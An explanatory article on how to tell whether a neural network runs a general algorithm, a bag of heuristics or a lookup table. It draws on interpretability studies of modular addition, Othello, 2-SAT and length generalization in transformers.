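# How to test whether a neural network runs a general algorithm or a collection of heuristics

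## What separates an algorithm, a set of heuristics and a lookup table

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights gradually, over many examples, until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody specifies the method the network should use, so a good score on a task doesn't show which method it learned. The network may have learned a *general algorithm*, a single finite procedure that gives the right answer on every input of the task, including inputs of sizes that never appeared in training. It may have learned a *lookup table*, which stores a separate answer for each input. Or it may rely on *heuristics*, rules that each respond to one pattern in the input and help towards the answer on only some inputs. A *bag of heuristics* is a large collection of such rules whose separate contributions add up to the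 output, with no fixed order of steps.

An algorithm, a set of heuristics and a lookup table differ in how they handle inputs that nobody has tried yet. If we know that a network runs a general algorithm for addition, we have reason to trust it with numbers longer than any in its training data. A lookup table has no entries for those numbers, and whether a set of heuristics adds them correctly depends on which rules apply.

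The term "bag of heuristics" dates from about 2020 or earlier. According to the post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote then that systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) look like a "grab bag of heuristics". In July 2024, jylin04's post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* used the term for a small network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Later that year, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the way language models, networks that predict the next piece of a text, do arithmetic.

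### Three ways to add 347 and 285

Someone adding 347 and 285 in columns starts at the right. 7 + 5 is 12, so they write 2 and carry 1. Then 4 + 8 + 1 is 13, so they write 3 and carry 1. Finally, 3 + 2 + 1 is 6, which gives 632. The same short instructions work for numbers with four hundred digits.

A lookup table for adding two numbers from 0 to 999 has a row for every pair, which makes a million rows. One row stores 632 as the sum of 347 and 285. The table gives the correct sum for every pair in that range but has no row for 1,000 + 1.

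A bag of heuristics can compute 347 + 285 by combining rules that each raise the scores of some possible answers. Both numbers are odd, so one rule raises every even answer. Another rule responds to a final 7 together with a final 5 and raises every answer that ends in 2. A third applies when the first number is in the 340s and the second is in the 280s, and it raises every answer from 620 to 638. This leaves 622 and 632 tied. A fourth rule, for a first number of at least 345 and a second of at least 285, raises the answers from 630 upwards, which gives 632 the highest score. The rule about even answers was redundant, since every number that ends in 2 is even. A bag of heuristics can contain such redundancy because nobody designs it. Real networks do have rules of this sort. For example, Nikankin and colleagues describe a neuron that is highly active on subtractions whose answer lies between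 150 and 180.

### The cases in between

Algorithms, sets of heuristics and lookup tables differ more by degree than by kind. Column addition, for example, uses a small lookup table, the hundred sums of two single digits that schoolchildren memorize. It is an algorithm because it follows a fixed procedure for using that table.

Rules can also combine so systematically that they no longer look like a bag of heuristics. *Grammars rule combinatorics and generalization*, an essay on building complex systems out of simple rules, distinguishes combining rules by OR from combining them by AND. If rules combine by OR, each covers its own set of inputs, and inputs outside those sets aren't covered. Combining by AND lets a few rules distinguish many cases. When adding two numbers up to 999, for example, ten rules for the last digit and two hundred for the block of ten (the 620s, the 630s and so on)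 are enough to single out any of the 1,999 possible sums. But choosing the 630s over the 620s requires taking the carry into account, and a set of rules that always does this correctly is close to being a column adder.

The word "heuristic" can apparently be used very broadly before it loses its meaning. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, which defends heuristics as a useful model of everything a network computes, concedes that basically anything decomposes into composed heuristics if the bag may be infinitely large. The definition therefore needs the clause about order. Once one rule has to finish before another can use its output, the computation has steps, and calling the whole thing a bag no longer rules anything out.

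A network can also run an algorithm unreliably. Suppose it does column addition but occasionally loses a carry. On 347 + 285, losing the carry from the units column gives 622, the same wrong answer that the bag of rules could not exclude without its last rule. A single error of this kind therefore provides very little evidence about which sort of solution produced it.

A single network can also combine different kinds of solution. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined networks that had memorized wrong answers from their training data but could still solve new problems. When the researchers replaced part of such a network's internal activity with activity from a copy that predated the memorization, recall of the wrong answers fell sharply and accuracy on held-out problems returned to 100%. The memorized answers depended on what the paper calls outlier heuristics, spread over neurons, rather than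 on a lookup table.

The mixture may shift during training, so a conclusion about a network applies only to the point in training at which it was tested. In *grokking*, a network first memorizes its examples and does badly on new ones, then, after a long period of little apparent change, abruptly starts to get the new ones right. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that measures of the network's internal complexity tend to rise while it memorizes and fall just as it begins to generalize, which is what one would expect if a short rule had replaced a long list.

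The question of which algorithm a network runs can have more than one right answer. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose edges represent operations on some kind of data, and distinguishes it from the programs that implement it. On this definition, one program implements many algorithms. For example, one version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers takes remainders, and another obtains each remainder by repeated subtraction. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but not vice versa. Similarly, "the network adds column by column" and "the network adds column by column from a table of single-digit sums" can both be true of the same network.

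Formally, then, the complete list of a network's weights is also an algorithm. Seiller argues that such a list is not informative, and proposes requiring succinctness: a program of size *n* has a succinct algorithm if it implements one of size at most *f(n)*, where *f* grows more slowly than *n*. A counting argument shows that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm goes to zero as *n* grows. This result covers all possible programs, and training does not pick among them at random, so it gives no estimate of the share for trained networks. It does suggest that the presence of a short algorithm inside a network should not be assumed without evidence.

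### What a network computes and how it computes it

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, distinguishes behavioural studies from mechanistic ones. A behavioural study treats the model as a black box and collects pairs of inputs and outputs over a finite test set. A mechanistic study examines the weights and internal activity that produce the outputs. The column adder and the million-row table give the same answer for every pair of numbers up to 999, so a behavioural study confined to that range cannot tell them apart.

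The two questions are also separate inside a network, as the Othello network illustrates. Its input is only a sequence of moves. Yet Beckmann and Queloz recount that researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its internal activity with near-perfect accuracy. When the researchers edited that internal board, the network's moves changed to fit. The network may still not work out the board the way a player would. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* examined how the network computes the board and found many local rules. One of them fires when a player moves to square A4 while B4 and C4 are not blank, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Sometimes this is wrong because B4 or C4 belongs to the player, and later layers correct the mistake. The investigators could not rule out a single compact algorithm running alongside the rules. However, the network's top choice is an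 illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions, an error that a simple logical program for Othello would never make.

### Inside a transformer

To ask how a network computes something, one needs names for its parts. Most of the research concerns *transformers*, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as *tokens*: words, pieces of words, or numbers. (Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000.) Each token becomes a long list of numbers, the starting value of a running internal state called the *residual stream*. Every layer of the network adds something to this state. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, with minor details left out,

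*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(*h*ₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(*h*′ₗ)

where *h*ₗ is the state after layer *l*, and *h*′ₗ is the state halfway through the layer, once the attention part has made its addition. Because everything enters by addition, the final state is the starting value plus the sum of all the contributions. This lets a researcher take out one contribution and see what difference it makes.

The attention part consists of *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text. A head assigns a weight to each position it can draw on, then copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works within one position and consists of *neurons*. Each neuron computes a single number, its *activation*, from the current state and adds its own fixed pattern to the state in proportion to that number. A neuron that is active only for certain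 inputs and whose pattern favours certain answers is a natural place to look for a heuristic. After the last layer, the network converts the state into *logits*, one score for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get a higher probability of coming next.

### Circuits, patching and ablation on one small task

Much of the work on these parts uses a task called *indirect object identification*. The network receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied this task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy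 for the same model. This figure is probably lower because the right name had to outscore every other word in the vocabulary, not just the wrong name.

A three-step algorithm solves the task: find all the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. A simpler heuristic, "output the first name", also gives the right answer on the sentence above, but it fails if the names in the opening clause are swapped so that the sentence begins "When John and Mary". A test set that used only the original order would not distinguish the heuristic from the algorithm.

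Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out most of the task. A subset of components claimed to carry out a given task is called a *circuit*. The three main groups of heads in this circuit match the three steps. The first group detects that "John" has occurred before, the second turns attention away from "John", and the third copies the remaining name to the output.

They found the circuit with a form of *activation patching*. The basic version needs two inputs, here the sentence about Mary and John and the same sentence with three unrelated names. The researcher runs the network on the first sentence but replaces one head's activation with the one it had on the second, computes the later layers from there, and records how far Mary's lead over John shrinks. A large drop means that the head carries information the task depends on. *A Circuit for Plural Reference*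 (2026) notes that the method finds components with either a direct or an indirect effect, so a head may show up only because a later head relies on it. Wang and colleagues introduced a variant, path patching, that restricts the replacement to chosen routes through the network to separate direct effects from indirect ones.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. The crudest way is to set its activation to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the usual average. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeroing and instead used average activations over sentences with three unrelated names. These averages preserve the information that a name appears in a given position but erase which name appears twice. A researcher can also ablate everything outside the claimed circuit. The circuit's *faithfulness* is how much of the full network's behaviour then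 remains.

### What each kind of solution predicts

The table lists predictions for a clean case of each kind, using addition as the example. Each prediction still needs examination. An *interchange intervention* is a patching test in which a written algorithm specifies in advance what the output should become. The *description length* test measures the number of bits needed to state an explanation together with its exceptions.

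| Test | General algorithm | Bag of heuristics | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs longer than any in training | Right, or gradually worse if each step carries some noise | Right only where the learned rules still happen to apply | Wrong, because there are no entries |
| Pattern of errors | Few errors, each traceable to a slip in one step, such as a lost carry | Errors cluster where few rules apply or where rules conflict | Errors wherever an entry is missing, with no link to the steps of a calculation |
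| Deliberate search for failures | Finds little beyond occasional slips | Finds whole families of similar inputs that fail | Succeeds at once outside the stored range |
| Interchange intervention | Swapping the carry between two sums changes the answer as the algorithm predicts | The answer shifts as predicted on some inputs only | No carry to swap |
| Ablation of one component | One step fails on every input that needs it | Accuracy drops on inputs that fit the lost rule and hardly elsewhere | Individual answers disappear |
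| Description length | Short, and the same however many inputs it covers | Grows with the number of rules and exceptions | Grows in step with the number of inputs |

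## Choosing the input domain, and why small finite domains cannot settle the question

Each prediction in that table depends on which inputs belong to the task. "The network adds" could refer to pairs of single digits, pairs up to 999 or whole numbers of any length. A lookup table could plausibly explain the first but cannot explain the last. An investigator must therefore first state the domain, the full set of inputs that the claim covers. A written algorithm doesn't specify its domain, because its instructions don't fix what *x* and *y* stand for. As Seiller points out, Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor appears in the *Elements* once for whole numbers and once for magnitudes such as line segments, and it also works for polynomials.

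The investigator also has to state a *task distribution*, which is the set of inputs in the test and how often each comes up. Suppose a network gets every sum wrong when both numbers are below 10 and every other sum right. On pairs drawn evenly from 0 to 999 it scores 99.99%, because only 100 of the million pairs have both numbers below 10. If the investigator instead chose the length of each number first, with one, two and three digits equally likely, the network would fail one question in nine.

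### A machine that stores every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block showed in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour can reveal little about the process behind it. He imagined a machine built for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person. Programmers store every possible conversation of a fixed length in which one side's replies are sensible. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next reply. A judge could not distinguish it from an intelligent speaker, even though it only looks up its replies. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

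His argument applies to any finite domain, so even a perfect score on every pair up to 999 cannot distinguish the column adder from the million-row table.

Scott Aaronson replied in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the size of the table matters. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ strings of 1,000 characters. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ were a sensible conversation, the table would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰). Any machine that could exist would have to produce its replies in some other way.

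Block's argument still holds as a claim about what is conceivable. Aaronson's is more useful for testing a real network, because it leads us to calculate how big the lookup table would be and whether the network could store it.

### The table for addition modulo 113

In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and wrap around like hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The transformer became the standard example of a network whose algorithm researchers have read from its weights.

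There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. Storing one of 113 possible answers takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, so a table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits (11 kilobytes). A table that ignores the order of the two numbers needs about half of that. Going by its layer sizes, the network has about 227,000 weights. At the usual 32 bits per weight, that is 7.3 million bits, or 83 times the size of the full table. Even at one bit per weight, the full table would fit more than twice over.

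Trained networks don't use all of their nominal capacity, but another experiment by Nanda and colleagues suggests that they use enough to store the full table for 113. They trained networks with the same hidden layers on addition modulo 401, using only 10% of the pairs. These networks learned their training answers but never generalized. Storing those 16,080 answers takes about 139,000 bits, which is more than the entire table for 113 requires. The networks were somewhat larger, at about 300,000 weights, but the comparison still makes it hard to argue that a table for 113 wouldn't fit.

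Researchers also cannot test the network on larger numbers, because it has one token for each number from 0 to 112 and none for 113 or 1,000.

### What held-out answers rule out

Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the other 8,940 or so. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on the held-out pairs after around 10,000 passes through the training data. If it had stored only the training answers, it would have had to guess the rest and got about one in 113 right. It did behave that way before it grokked, and after about 1,400 passes it had memorized only the training pairs.

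So the held-out score rules out a table of the training pairs, either alone or combined with the rule that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*. About 30% of the held-out pairs appear in the training set with *a* and *b* swapped, so a table with that rule would score only about 30%.

With one more rule, a lookup table could get every held-out question right. Taking 1 from one number and adding it to the other leaves the sum unchanged, so 100 + 50 is the same as 101 + 49. For each of the 113 possible sums, about 34 of the 113 pairs that produce it are in the training set, so a system could keep shifting by 1 until it reached a stored pair. That system would still be largely a lookup table. A large set of overlapping heuristics could also get every held-out question right. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires looking inside the network.

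### Adding on a circle

The network that Nanda and colleagues describe turns numbers into angles. Take a dial with 113 marks and choose a whole number *k*, the frequency. Each number *a* sends the hand to mark *k* × *a*, wrapping around as needed. The procedure then has four steps, with *w* = 2π*k*/113:

1. The network's first layer of weights turns *a* and *b* into the positions of two hands, given by cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
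2. The attention heads and neurons add the angles by means of the identities cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which is largest, at exactly 1, when *c* is the right answer.
4. The network adds up these values over several frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

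For 100 + 50 with *k* = 14, the hands are at marks 44 and 22, which add up to 66. The right answer, 37, is also at mark 66, but 45 is at mark 65, so on this dial alone 45 scores 0.998 against 1 for 37. Other frequencies separate the two answers. With *k* = 35, their marks are almost opposite each other, and 45 scores −0.99. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Several checks support this reading. The map from the neurons to the output scores consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The activations of 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a formula in a single frequency, and replacing those activations with the formula's values left accuracy unchanged. Removing the ten patterns made the network worse than uniform guessing. Keeping only those ten halved its *loss*, the measure of error that training minimizes.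 Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same procedure with different sets of three or four frequencies.

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) added a check on whether small errors in each step build up. They found a perfect match when they counted two internal states as equal if both had the same effect on the rest of the computation. When they rounded the values from step 2 to one decimal place and compared them directly, the match failed on every input. The trigonometric account therefore predicts the effects of the internal values much better than it predicts the values themselves.

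### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

The same task also has a second solution. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named the procedure above the Clock and found that similar networks often prefer another one, the Pizza. The Clock has to multiply sines and cosines together. The Pizza only averages the positions of the two hands, which gives a point inside the dial. The line from the centre through this point has half the angle of the sum, up to a half turn that disappears on doubling, so it shows which "slice" the answer belongs to. The score for an answer *c* becomes

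|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The second factor is the Clock's score, and the first depends on how far apart the two inputs are. If the hands point in nearly opposite directions, their average lies close to the centre and gives little information about the slice. With *k* = 14, this happens whenever the inputs differ by 4, and the signal falls to about 1% of full strength. With *k* = 35, the same inputs still give 73%.

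A single Pizza dial is closer to a heuristic than to an algorithm because it helps on only some inputs. Several dials cover the whole domain by adding up their contributions in no particular order, as a bag of heuristics does, yet one short formula describes all of them. Zhong and colleagues report that networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and that small changes in width or attention strength can abruptly switch a network from one procedure to the other. Held-out accuracy would not reveal the switch.

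By 2025, researchers had several apparently unrelated interpretations of how networks do modular addition. Simple networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while transformers used only a handful. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had extended the circle picture to networks trained on permutation groups, and researchers disagree about how to interpret those networks too. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken and colleagues proposed that Clock and Pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from several remainders. For example, 52 is the only number from 0 to 104 that leaves 1 when divided by 3, 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7.

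The number 113 is prime, so it doesn't split up this way, but a dial can do something similar. On the dial with *k* = 14, numbers that are 8 apart land one mark apart, so the hand's position gives roughly the remainder after division by 8. A dial with a different *k* groups the numbers differently, and only the right answer fits well on every dial. According to this account, the number of dials needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

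The common account describes what the Clock and Pizza algorithms share but omits how each computes the answer from its circular representations of the inputs. The common account and a more detailed one can both be true of the same network, just as column addition is a general procedure that also uses a table of single-digit sums. A claim that a network runs a particular algorithm has to specify how much detail it includes, because outputs on a finite domain don't determine which algorithm produced them.

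### A transformer that tries 32 assignments

Even a domain much too large for a table of answers can be too small for a test to distinguish an efficient algorithm from brute force. For example, a 2-SAT problem gives a list of clauses, each joining two conditions with "or", and asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The clauses "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)" are satisfiable because x₀ can be true and the other two false. The textbook algorithm follows chains of implications (if x₀ is false, x₁ must be true) and stays fast as the number of variables grows. Brute force tries all 2ⁿ assignments of *n* variables.

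Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 1.2 million formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. It answered 99.76% of the test formulas correctly. Even if each clause must join two different variables, there are 40 possible clauses and about 10¹⁶ sequences of ten, far too many for a network with roughly 400,000 weights to store in a table with their answers.

The researchers concluded that the network uses brute force. The first layer gathers each clause into a single position. In the second layer, only 34 of the 512 neurons matter, and all of them push the output towards "satisfiable". Each tends to activate on formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and strong activation in any one of them is enough to make the network answer "satisfiable". Five variables have 32 possible assignments, so 34 neurons can cover them all.

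The network seems to check assignments, though less neatly than this account suggests. The simplest version of the account treats each neuron as a detector that switches on if any assignment on its own short list satisfies the formula. Replacing the neurons with these detectors changed the network's answer on at most 0.3% of formulas, but the detectors got the on-off pattern across the 34 neurons wrong on up to 31% of formulas. A more complicated version, with a decision tree for each neuron, reduced this to 18%. The low rate of changed answers also depended on making the active neurons artificially strong. Without that adjustment, the replacement changed between 13% and 25% of answers, depending on the version.

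Trying every assignment is in principle a general algorithm, but this network has particular assignments built into particular neurons. It would have to cover 64 assignments for six variables and more than a million for twenty. Measuring accuracy on new five-variable formulas does not reveal this limitation, however many are tested.

### Making the domain grow

One remedy is to retrain the network on a series of increasingly large domains. Nanda and colleagues did this for modular addition with moduli of 53, 109 and 401. They found the trigonometric procedure again at 53 and 109, with three to five frequencies each time. At 401, with 30% of the pairs used for training, the network generalized immediately, without a separate memorization stage.

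With the smallest modulus, 53, the networks never generalized under the original settings. They did so only after the researchers made *weight decay*, a constant pressure in training towards smaller weights, five times stronger. Nanda and colleagues suspect that memorizing was easy because there are only 2,809 pairs in total. A memorized solution becomes more complex as the number of training examples grows, whereas the trigonometric procedure stays about equally complex. On this view, a small domain makes a memorized table hard to detect and also makes training more likely to produce one.

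Retraining gives evidence about what training tends to find, not about a single network that handles every size. It also makes comparing the network with the table more informative. The last row below is a projection, and all rows assume the same hidden layers.

| Modulus | Pairs | Bits to store every answer | Weights | Bits at 32 per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 2,809 | 16,000 | 211,000 | 6.8 million |
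| 113 | 12,769 | 87,000 | 227,000 | 7.3 million |
| 401 | 160,801 | 1.4 million | 300,000 | 9.6 million |
| 1,300 | 1,690,000 | 17.5 million | 531,000 | 17.0 million |

A network of this design that was right on every pair modulo 1,300 could not have stored each answer separately, even if it used every bit of every weight. In practice, it would reach its storage limit at a much smaller modulus. The domain grows even faster when the network has to add more numbers at a time. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) covers sums of two to five numbers, including a transformer trained to add four numbers modulo 31. That task has 923,521 possible inputs, compared with 961 for two numbers. For 2-SAT, adding variables enlarges the domain. A network that needs one neuron for each assignment can handle at most nine variables with 512 neurons, whereas the implication method has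 no such limit.

Small domains are even less informative for language models. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) examined addition and subtraction in Google's Gemma4-12B, using numbers and results from 0 to 99. A table could store the answers to all 5,050 expressions for each operation in about 34,000 bits, and the model has some 12 billion weights. Its internal workings also differ from those of the small networks. Swapping only the most wave-like part of the internal state that controls the answer had 23% of the effect of swapping all of it, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. A procedure found in a one-layer network is therefore at best a hypothesis about how a large one works.

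Testing addition on longer numbers can rule out a lookup table of whole answers. There are about 10¹² pairs of numbers with up to six digits, and storing their sums takes about 2 × 10¹³ bits, roughly a hundred times what 12 billion weights can hold at 16 bits each. A model of that size that adds six-digit numbers reliably must be doing something other than looking up whole answers, though it could still be relying on heuristics.

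## Testing on longer and unfamiliar inputs

One way to check whether a model adds by heuristics is to give it longer numbers than its training data contained. This is an *out-of-distribution test*, which uses inputs of a kind or size absent from training. The test needs careful design, because a model that uses a sound method can still fail it and one that uses a flawed method can pass.

### Designing the test

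Suppose a small transformer has learned to add numbers of up to 20 digits, and an investigator tests it on 40-digit numbers. The investigator should change only the number of digits and keep the layout of the sums, the mix of digits and the frequency of carries the same. Even then, the extra digits will occupy positions in the text that the network has never had to use, the longer answer will give more opportunities for a mistake, and long runs of carries will be more likely.

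Controls can separate these effects. The investigator can place a five-digit sum late in the text, after some filler. If the network gets it wrong, the unfamiliar positions are at least part of the problem. Having the network copy a 40-digit number tests whether it can handle a string of that length at all. Comparing 40-digit sums with no carries to those with many shows whether carrying is the difficulty. Testing many lengths, such as 21, 25 and 40 digits, also helps, because the way accuracy declines with length is often more informative than any single score.

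Researchers who generated the training data know which inputs lie outside it, but outsiders rarely know this about a commercial language model. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, addressed this problem by generating logic puzzles at random from so many possibilities that the same puzzles are very unlikely to appear in any training data.

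Most of the research concerns input length, but investigators can also change other properties, such as which digits appear together or, for networks that do regression from examples in a prompt, the scale of the numbers.

### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs

Success on inputs longer than those in training is called *length generalization*. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on seven tasks. The networks generalized well on four: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol in a sequence, sorting, and copying a sequence in which no symbol repeats. A network trained to count through sequences of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on sequences of 100. The networks generalized poorly on the other three: ordinary addition, copying with repeated symbols, and parity (deciding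 whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s). On addition and parity, they did no better than chance on inputs just five tokens longer than those in training.

Zhou and colleagues explain the divide with RASP, a programming language in which each basic operation is something a transformer can do. RASP programs have no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A restricted version, RASP-L, also forbids arithmetic on positions and allows only simple comparisons such as "earlier than" or "next to". The *RASP-L conjecture* says that a transformer is likely to length-generalize on a task under three conditions:

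1. A single transformer can do the task at every length.
2. A RASP-L program can express the method.
3. The training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it and then fails on longer inputs.

Copying illustrates the second condition. If no symbol repeats, a program can look up the last symbol it wrote and write the one that follows it in the original sequence. Repeated symbols make that rule ambiguous, so the program has to calculate exact positions. The third condition fits another of their results, that networks trained on counting sequences of a single length didn't generalize at all.

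Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. Their version uses C-RASP, a related language whose programs mostly count how often something has occurred so far. Their idealized training procedure finds a transformer that is right on every input up to length *n*/2 and is close to the simplest such transformer, by a particular measure of simplicity. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then for large enough *n* the transformer is also right on every input up to length *n*. Roughly, this works because the simplicity measure leaves only a finite number of candidate algorithms, so training on long enough inputs eliminates every candidate that makes a mistake at some length.

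The theorem gives no figure for how large *n* has to be, and real training neither covers every input nor minimizes this measure, but its predictions did well in experiments. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 simple formal languages, using sequences of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on sequences of 101 to 150. The networks generalized on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found a C-RASP program and failed on the other four, for which they had proved that none exists. Huang and colleagues also proved that ordinary addition of *n*-digit numbers falls outside the class of tasks the theorem covers. A transformer trained by the idealized procedure on longer and longer sums would have to keep growing in some respect, such as its number of layers or its numerical precision.

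According to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), if two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on every input up to a certain length, they agree at all lengths. In principle, a finite test could then show that a transformer matches a correct one at all lengths. However, the test would have to include every input up to that length, and there are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers alone.

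In practice, progress has been slower. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) points to growing evidence that length generalization often doesn't depend on model size or the number of training examples, so we can't assume that a larger network will generalize to longer inputs. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), reliable generalization to much longer inputs remains hard to achieve even with careful tuning.

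None of this shows that a network that generalizes is running the corresponding RASP-L program. Zhou and colleagues explicitly claim only that the existence of such a program predicts success. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) doubts even that a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large transformer with random starting weights probably mixes many computations chaotically.

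### How a sound method can fail

A network that gives wrong answers on long inputs isn't running a general algorithm in the strict sense, but there are at least three possible explanations for the errors besides heuristics.

One reason a network may fail on longer inputs is that it lacks usable information about where each token is. Many transformers mark each position in the text by adding a learned list of numbers, called a *position encoding*, to the token there. If no training text was longer than 60 tokens, the encoding for position 80 is still at or near its random starting value. Even a network with a good method for adding would then receive garbled input. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by packing several problems into each training text and shifting them around, so that every position got some training. Huang and colleagues started each problem at a random position for the same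 reason.

A network can also run out of layers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how transformers simulate *automata*, simple machines that read one symbol at a time and move between a fixed set of states. A light switch is an automaton with two states, and its symbols are "press" and "do nothing". Finding its final state after eight symbols takes eight steps if you apply them one at a time. But you can also combine the symbols in pairs, replacing two presses with "do nothing", for example. This reduces eight symbols to four, then two, then one, in three rounds.

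Liu and colleagues proved that such a shortcut exists for every automaton, with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough. The light switch, for example, needs one layer to count the presses and check whether the total is even. In experiments, transformers learned shortcuts through ordinary training, but these shortcuts did poorly on input lengths not seen in training.

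Like the 2-SAT network that checks 32 assignments, a shortcut of this kind is a systematic method with a size limit built in. Unlike a heuristic, it is exact at the lengths it was built for, but it isn't a general algorithm, because three rounds of pairing can't handle sixteen instructions. Changing the architecture can relax the limit. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports better generalization on copying, parity and addition when the network repeats the same layers more times for longer inputs. Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers to output each intermediate state, which guided the models to the step-by-step solution.

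The third explanation is that small errors accumulate. Suppose a network follows a correct procedure but gets each step wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, and never corrects itself. It completes *n* steps without error with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time on 100 steps and 37% on 1,000. Zhou and colleagues expected some decline even when a network has learned the right program, because training is noisy and the numbers inside the network have limited precision.

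In this kind of decline, accuracy falls by the same proportion with every additional step, with no sudden drop at the training length. A network that is almost perfect at 20 digits and almost always wrong at 22 has a different problem. Such a sudden drop suggests that something about the network is tied to the training lengths, which could be a set of heuristics but could also be its position encodings or its number of layers. The control with a short sum in a late position helps to tell these apart.

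Errors that accumulate steadily can also look like a sudden drop in accuracy if the graph has the wrong horizontal axis. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The table shows how often a solver that gets 99.9% of its moves right would finish without a mistake.

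| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Between eight and twelve disks, the solver goes from usually succeeding to almost never succeeding, although its method and error rate stay the same. Solution length grows differently in other puzzles. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) derives lengths proportional to the number of blocks in a block-stacking puzzle and roughly to the square of the number of pieces in a checkers puzzle. The same error rate would therefore produce three quite different curves of accuracy against the number of pieces.

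### How a flawed method can pass

A carry in addition can pass through several columns. In 12,345 + 17,655 = 30,000, the units add up to 10, and the carry passes through three pairs of digits that each add up to 9 before it reaches the leading digits.

A hypothetical adder might use only the three digit pairs to the right of each position to decide whether there is a carry (no real network is known to work exactly like this). On this sum it gives 20,000, because it doesn't use the units when it works out the first digit. But such sums are rare. Two random digits add up to 10 or more 45% of the time, and to exactly 9 only 10% of the time. The adder goes wrong when a pair that adds up to 10 or more has three pairs that add up to 9 immediately to its left, which has a probability of 0.45 × 0.1³, or 0.045%. A 50-digit sum has 47 places where this could start, so the adder gets about 98% of random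 50-digit sums right.

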